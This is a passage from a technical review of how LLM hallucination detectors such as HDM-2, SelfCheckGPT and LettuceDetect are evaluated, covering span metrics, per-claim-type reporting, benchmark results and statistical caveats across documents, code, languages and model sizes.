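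The unit of annotation can matter even more. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the usual metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. The detector in the ultrasound example also had an F1 of 0.27 when scored by overlapping characters, but it would be correct at the sentence level.

People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated spans of each answer. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing annotations, one person's spans lay inside the other's. Belikova and Rykov then treated one annotator's narrower spans as a prediction and the others' combined spans as the reference. Exact matching gave an F1 of 0.03, character overlap gave 0.61, and a new metric, Span Coverage F1, gave 1.00.

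Span Coverage F1 counts a prediction as correct if it lies entirely within a span the annotator marked. This is fair to a detector that marks "60" when the annotator marked "within 60 days". But a detector that marks a single character in every annotated span also gets a perfect score, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the metric alongside one that measures overlap.

Claim-level scores depend on how many claims a program splits the answer into. If one of five claims is false, the error rate is 20%, but if another program splits the same answer into ten claims and only one is false, the rate is 10%.

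*SHAM-Bench* (2026) reduces some of these problems by combining several span-level datasets into one benchmark, so that every detector is tested on the same data. But about 41% of its examples come from RAGTruth, and according to the paper, unclear span boundaries and noisy labels remain.

### What a report by claim type should contain

A company can't predict how a detector will perform on its own responses from one overall score, because its mix of claims will differ from the benchmark's. Suppose a test on 1,000 sentences gives these results:

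| Type of claim | Sentences | Errors caught | Sound sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based | 600 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 570 |
| Common-knowledge | 250 | 5 of 10 | 24 of 240 |
| Enterprise-specific | 100 | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| Innocuous | 50 | – | 1 of 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 34 of 50 | 76 of 950 |

Overall, the detector catches 68% of errors and wrongly flags 8% of sound sentences. More than half of the false alarms come from enterprise-specific claims, which make up a tenth of the text. At a company where such claims make up 40% of sentences and context-based claims 30%, the same detector would flag 22% of sound sentences. The company could predict this from the separate rates for each claim type and the share of each type, but not from the overall rates alone.

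The counts matter as well as the percentages. A detector that catches five of ten common-knowledge errors has a recall of 50%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

The share of answers that contain a hallucination also differs between models. In RAGTruth's question answering, it is 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. A detector that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would have a precision of 27% on GPT-4's answers and 89% on Llama 2 7B's.

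A report of response-level results should also state the aggregation rule, the threshold, and the data on which the developers chose the threshold. Belikova and Rykov ask for any score to come with its aggregation rule, calibration method and source of training labels. The TRIVIA+ team chose thresholds for SelfCheckGPT by maximising F1. On RAGTruth's question answering, one version of SelfCheckGPT then had a recall of 93.8%, a precision of 20.9% and an accuracy of 35.8%. These figures imply that it flagged about 81% of the answers as hallucinated, when only about 18% were. Its F1 was 34%, compared with 31% for flagging every answer.

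Paudel and colleagues meet part of this standard by reporting separate results for the two checks, but they don't give the thresholds used for those results or the share of each label in HDMBench.

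## Do the detectors hold up on texts and models they were not built for?

Few people outside AIMon have published tests of HDM-2. Ridder and colleagues tested it on HDMBench, which AIMon built and also used for training. Lu and colleagues appear to be the only outsiders who tested it on unfamiliar text. Neither team separated the errors by type of claim, and no other outside evaluation of HDM-2 or any similar detector seems to do so.

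### Long reasoning about internet standards

Lu and colleagues built their questions from Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet protocols, so that every answer could be checked against a public text. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, answered each of 1,515 questions five times. Its reasoning averaged between 1,029 and 1,409 tokens, depending on the group of questions.

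| Group | Questions | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, such as a publication date | 439 | Gave a consistent wrong answer at least four times in five |
| "Why" questions based on true facts | 500 | Answered correctly all five times |
| "Why" questions containing three false facts | 484 | Failed to correct them all at least four times in five |
| The same kind of question | 92 | Corrected all three every time |

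The team then tested seven detectors, using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate it). Five of them are shown here.

| Detector | What it measures | Accuracy | AUROC | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning among repeated answers | 78.95% | 0.85 | Days |
| Spectral entropy | The structure of hidden states | 61.59% | 0.50 | Minutes |
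| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement with repeated answers | 54.67% | 0.71 | Hours |
| Logit entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | 53.24% | 0.53 | Minutes |
| HDM-2 | Its score for the whole response | 36.67% | 0.45 | Minutes |

HDM-2 had the lowest accuracy of all seven. Its AUROC, which covers every threshold, was only 0.45, so a badly chosen threshold can't be the whole explanation. When a sound text was paired with a hallucinated one, HDM-2 gave the sound text the higher hallucination score slightly more than half the time.

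Semantic entropy did best but took up to two hours for an input of 1,014 tokens. Its scores also appear to come from a very small test. Its accuracy of 78.95% and its recall and F1 of 81.82% exactly match a test of 19 answers in which 11 were hallucinated and the method caught nine of those but wrongly flagged two of the other eight. A multiple of 19 answers in the same proportions would also match, but if there were only 19, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would be about 57% to 91%.

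The same kind of calculation from HDM-2's accuracy, recall (32.85%) and F1 (21.00%) implies that 26% of its test items were hallucinated, compared with 58% for semantic entropy. Either the two methods were tested on different samples or the reported scores are averages over the groups. Either way, the ranking is less reliable than such precise scores make it appear.

### Why protocol facts fit neither check

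One question was which older document RFC 3866 replaced. R1 misidentified RFC 3866 as a standard for email headers and, after much hesitation, wrongly answered that it hadn't replaced any. RFC 3866 is about language tags in LDAP, a protocol for directory services.

This claim isn't enterprise-specific, since anyone can look it up. It would be context-based if the detector had the RFC, but HDM-2 probably didn't, because Lu and colleagues chose methods that need no external knowledge base. That leaves common knowledge. An established source settles the claim, but a small model has probably never learned the answer. The first group of questions favors facts like this, because it contains only questions that R1 consistently got wrong, and R1 is far larger than the 3-billion-parameter version of HDM-2 that AIMon released.

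The questions with false premises may be worse for HDM-2, because it treats the prompt as part of the context. Its context check should pass an answer that repeats the three false facts, since that agrees with the prompt, and flag an answer that corrects them, since that contradicts it. The test labels these answers the opposite way, which alone could push AUROC below 0.5. This explanation is inferred from the design of the test, and nobody has measured the effect.

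Reasoning also differs from a finished answer because the model can retract earlier claims. When questions contained false facts, R1 rejected 45% of those facts in its reasoning and corrected another 29%. Even when the answer was correct, there was an average of one false claim per four reasoning chains. A detector that scores every sentence may flag claims that the model has already retracted.

The result is a good reason not to use HDM-2 on specialist material without the relevant documents. It is much weaker evidence of how HDM-2 would perform with the RFC in its context, which is how AIMon intends people to use it.

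### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and every detector scored the same answers. The table averages AUROC over the four models. Its first three datasets supply a document, and its last two rely on general knowledge.

| Detector | RAGTruth | XSum (news summaries) | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
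|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| PRISM | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model if it was right | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

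SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are classifiers trained on hidden states, and they generally lead on both kinds of task. But no detector came first on both RAGTruth and TruthfulQA for any of the four models. Small gaps on TruthfulQA mean little, because it has only 817 questions and Li and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset for testing. With about 160 answers, an AUROC of 0.78 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 in either direction.

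Li and colleagues trained the three classifiers separately on 60% of each dataset, an advantage they wouldn't have in a new setting, so none of these scores shows how well a detector works on unfamiliar text. On TriviaQA, the gain over SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, was only about 0.02. On TruthfulQA it was about 0.11, and some of that could come from learning how answers in that dataset are worded.

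Other work also suggests that training on the target data matters. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* gives its conclusion in its title. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compares a general classifier with a specialist trained on RAGTruth, using hidden states from seven observer models. The specialist did better on RAGTruth with every observer. Observer size hardly mattered. The largest model had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the best AUROCs were all between 0.814 and 0.837.

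Changing the model that writes the answers can affect detection performance more than changing the detector. On RAGTruth's tasks, MIND had an AUROC of 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.84 for Qwen3 14B, even though Li and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model. A company that replaces the model behind its assistant can't assume that the old detection rates still apply.

Semantic entropy ranked first in the RFC test but last in this table. The number of samples may explain part of the difference, since Lu and colleagues describe drawing 20 for such methods and Li and colleagues drew five.

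*OpenHalDet* does not test HDM-2, LettuceDetect, MiniCheck or any other detector that compares an answer with a document. Its results on document tasks therefore show only how well signals from the answering model reveal errors.

GPT-4o-mini also supplied all the labels, by comparing each answer with reference answers. If the two classes are equally common and the labeller gets a share *e* of each wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to have

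(1 − 2*e*)*A* + *e*.

With *A* at 0.90 and *e* at 25%, the measured value is 0.70. Judging a one-word trivia answer is much easier than judging a summary, so the low scores on XSum may partly reflect worse labels. XSum's references are a poor standard for support because they are journalists' one-sentence summaries, which can contain facts missing from the article.

### Natural errors and long documents

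People labeled the test data for TRIVIA+, the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Its documents are much longer than RAGTruth's, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Every detector the paper tested had an F1 below 70% on both TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth's question answering.

The strongest detector on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, about three points ahead of a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on TRIVIA+. On RAGTruth, fine-tuning led by about five points. A prompted judge is therefore a reasonable choice for a company with no labelled examples of its own. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* supports this in a larger comparison of six sets of detection metrics on output from 37 models. Many of the metrics disagreed with human judgement, and GPT-4 evaluation gave the best results overall.

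Long documents hurt every detector. The table gives F1 on TRIVIA+ by the length of the context.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 71.2 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9 | 73.2 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 70.2 | 50.4 |

Some of the drop could occur because the share of hallucinations differs between the groups. For a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, F1 falls from 74% to 62% if that share goes from 35% to 20%. But the same change would affect all three detectors, and the prompted judge's score fell only half as much as the others', so the fine-tuned model apparently has trouble finding evidence in a long text.

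ReDeEP, which scores how much a model relied on its documents, had an F1 of about 62% on RAGTruth and 53% on TRIVIA+. It couldn't process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses because their contexts were too long. A 5,000-character limit is about two pages, so many contracts and manuals would exceed it and fall in the hardest group.

These figures concern document length. There is less evidence on answer length alone, except that false alarms accumulate over many sentences.

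### Code, tool results and other languages

LettuceDetect-large had the worst failure on a new kind of text. Kovács and colleagues, who made the detector, had trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on proposed fixes for real software bugs. About half of the fixes contained a small inserted error, such as a call to a PyTorch function named "set_active_device", which doesn't exist. The detector's F1 for locating the errors was 17%. Their newer LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (also called LettuceDetect-v2-2B), whose training data also included code, had an F1 of 60%.

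Four detectors that judge whole answers did no better than the older LettuceDetect at separating good code from bad.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.50 | 1.00 | About 50% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 0.50 | 0.86 | About 50% |
| Lynx-8B | 0.52 | 0.73 | About 52% |
| Granite-Guardian-4.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.90 | About 55% |

MiniCheck flagged practically everything, yet its F1 was 67%, the highest of the four. Like the prompted judges, these detectors rejected correct new code because the old files didn't contain it. A detector for code has to check instead whether the fix does what the user requested and whether the functions it calls exist.

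Hallucinations are easier to detect in answers about tool output, because the answer should repeat what the tool returned. Typical errors were a wrong version number, file name or count. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B had an F1 of 91% for detecting whether an answer contained an error and 72% for locating the errors. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b, given only a prompt, had 33% for locating them.

The scores for LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B may be too high. Language models inserted most of the errors in its test data, and the same method produced its training data, so the detector could have learned what inserted errors look like. The low score for LettuceDetect-large is easier to trust because its makers had no reason to want a low score.

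LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B also labels each error as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference. Its F1 for locating errors across the whole test set falls from 69% to 59% when the label must also be correct. The labels describe types of error rather than types of claim, but of the detectors covered here, this one has the closest thing to published results by claim type across so many kinds of text.

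Kovács and colleagues tested other languages with PsiloQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles in 14 languages. They measured intersection over union, the number of characters that both the detector and the reference mark as hallucinated, divided by the number that either marks. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B scored 0.724 in English and averaged 0.689 over all 14 languages. An earlier detector, trained by PsiloQA's creators, fell further, from 0.707 to 0.623. Both detectors were trained on examples in these languages, so they could do much worse in a language missing from their training.

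*OpenHalDet* includes Belebele, a multilingual reading test with multiple-choice questions. The best AUROC on Belebele ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 across the four answering models, and three different detectors scored highest on at least one model. RAGTruth and TruthfulQA are in English, so HDM-2's results on them don't show how well it would handle a returns policy written in French.

### Weaker and stronger generators

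Some methods give reversed scores on small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best method, which asks the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of only 0.688. Three others, including semantic entropy and a judge model, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. A developer could reverse these scores, but would first need labelled answers to discover the problem.

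The errors that stronger models still make may be harder to recognise. Li and colleagues also ran some of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which allows a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B | SQuAD, 8B | SQuAD, 70B | TruthfulQA, 8B | TruthfulQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
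| Asking the model if it was right | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On TriviaQA and SQuAD, all three methods did worse with the larger model. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so the larger model's lower error rate doesn't explain the drop. A likely reason is that the larger model no longer makes the easily detected mistakes, where a small model is uncertain or contradicts itself. On TruthfulQA, however, two of the three methods did better with the larger model. The two Llama models differ in version as well as size, and neither is close to the best models of late 2026.

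The Grounding Probe kept most of its AUROC on unfamiliar generators from 2023, but its F1 dropped where errors were rare. A company that upgrades its model could face errors that are both rarer and subtler. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers are bad, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. Its precision is 47%. If the new model halves the share of bad answers to 5%, and the detector catches only 60% of these subtler errors, precision falls to 24%. Reviewers would then find nothing wrong in about three out of four flagged answers.
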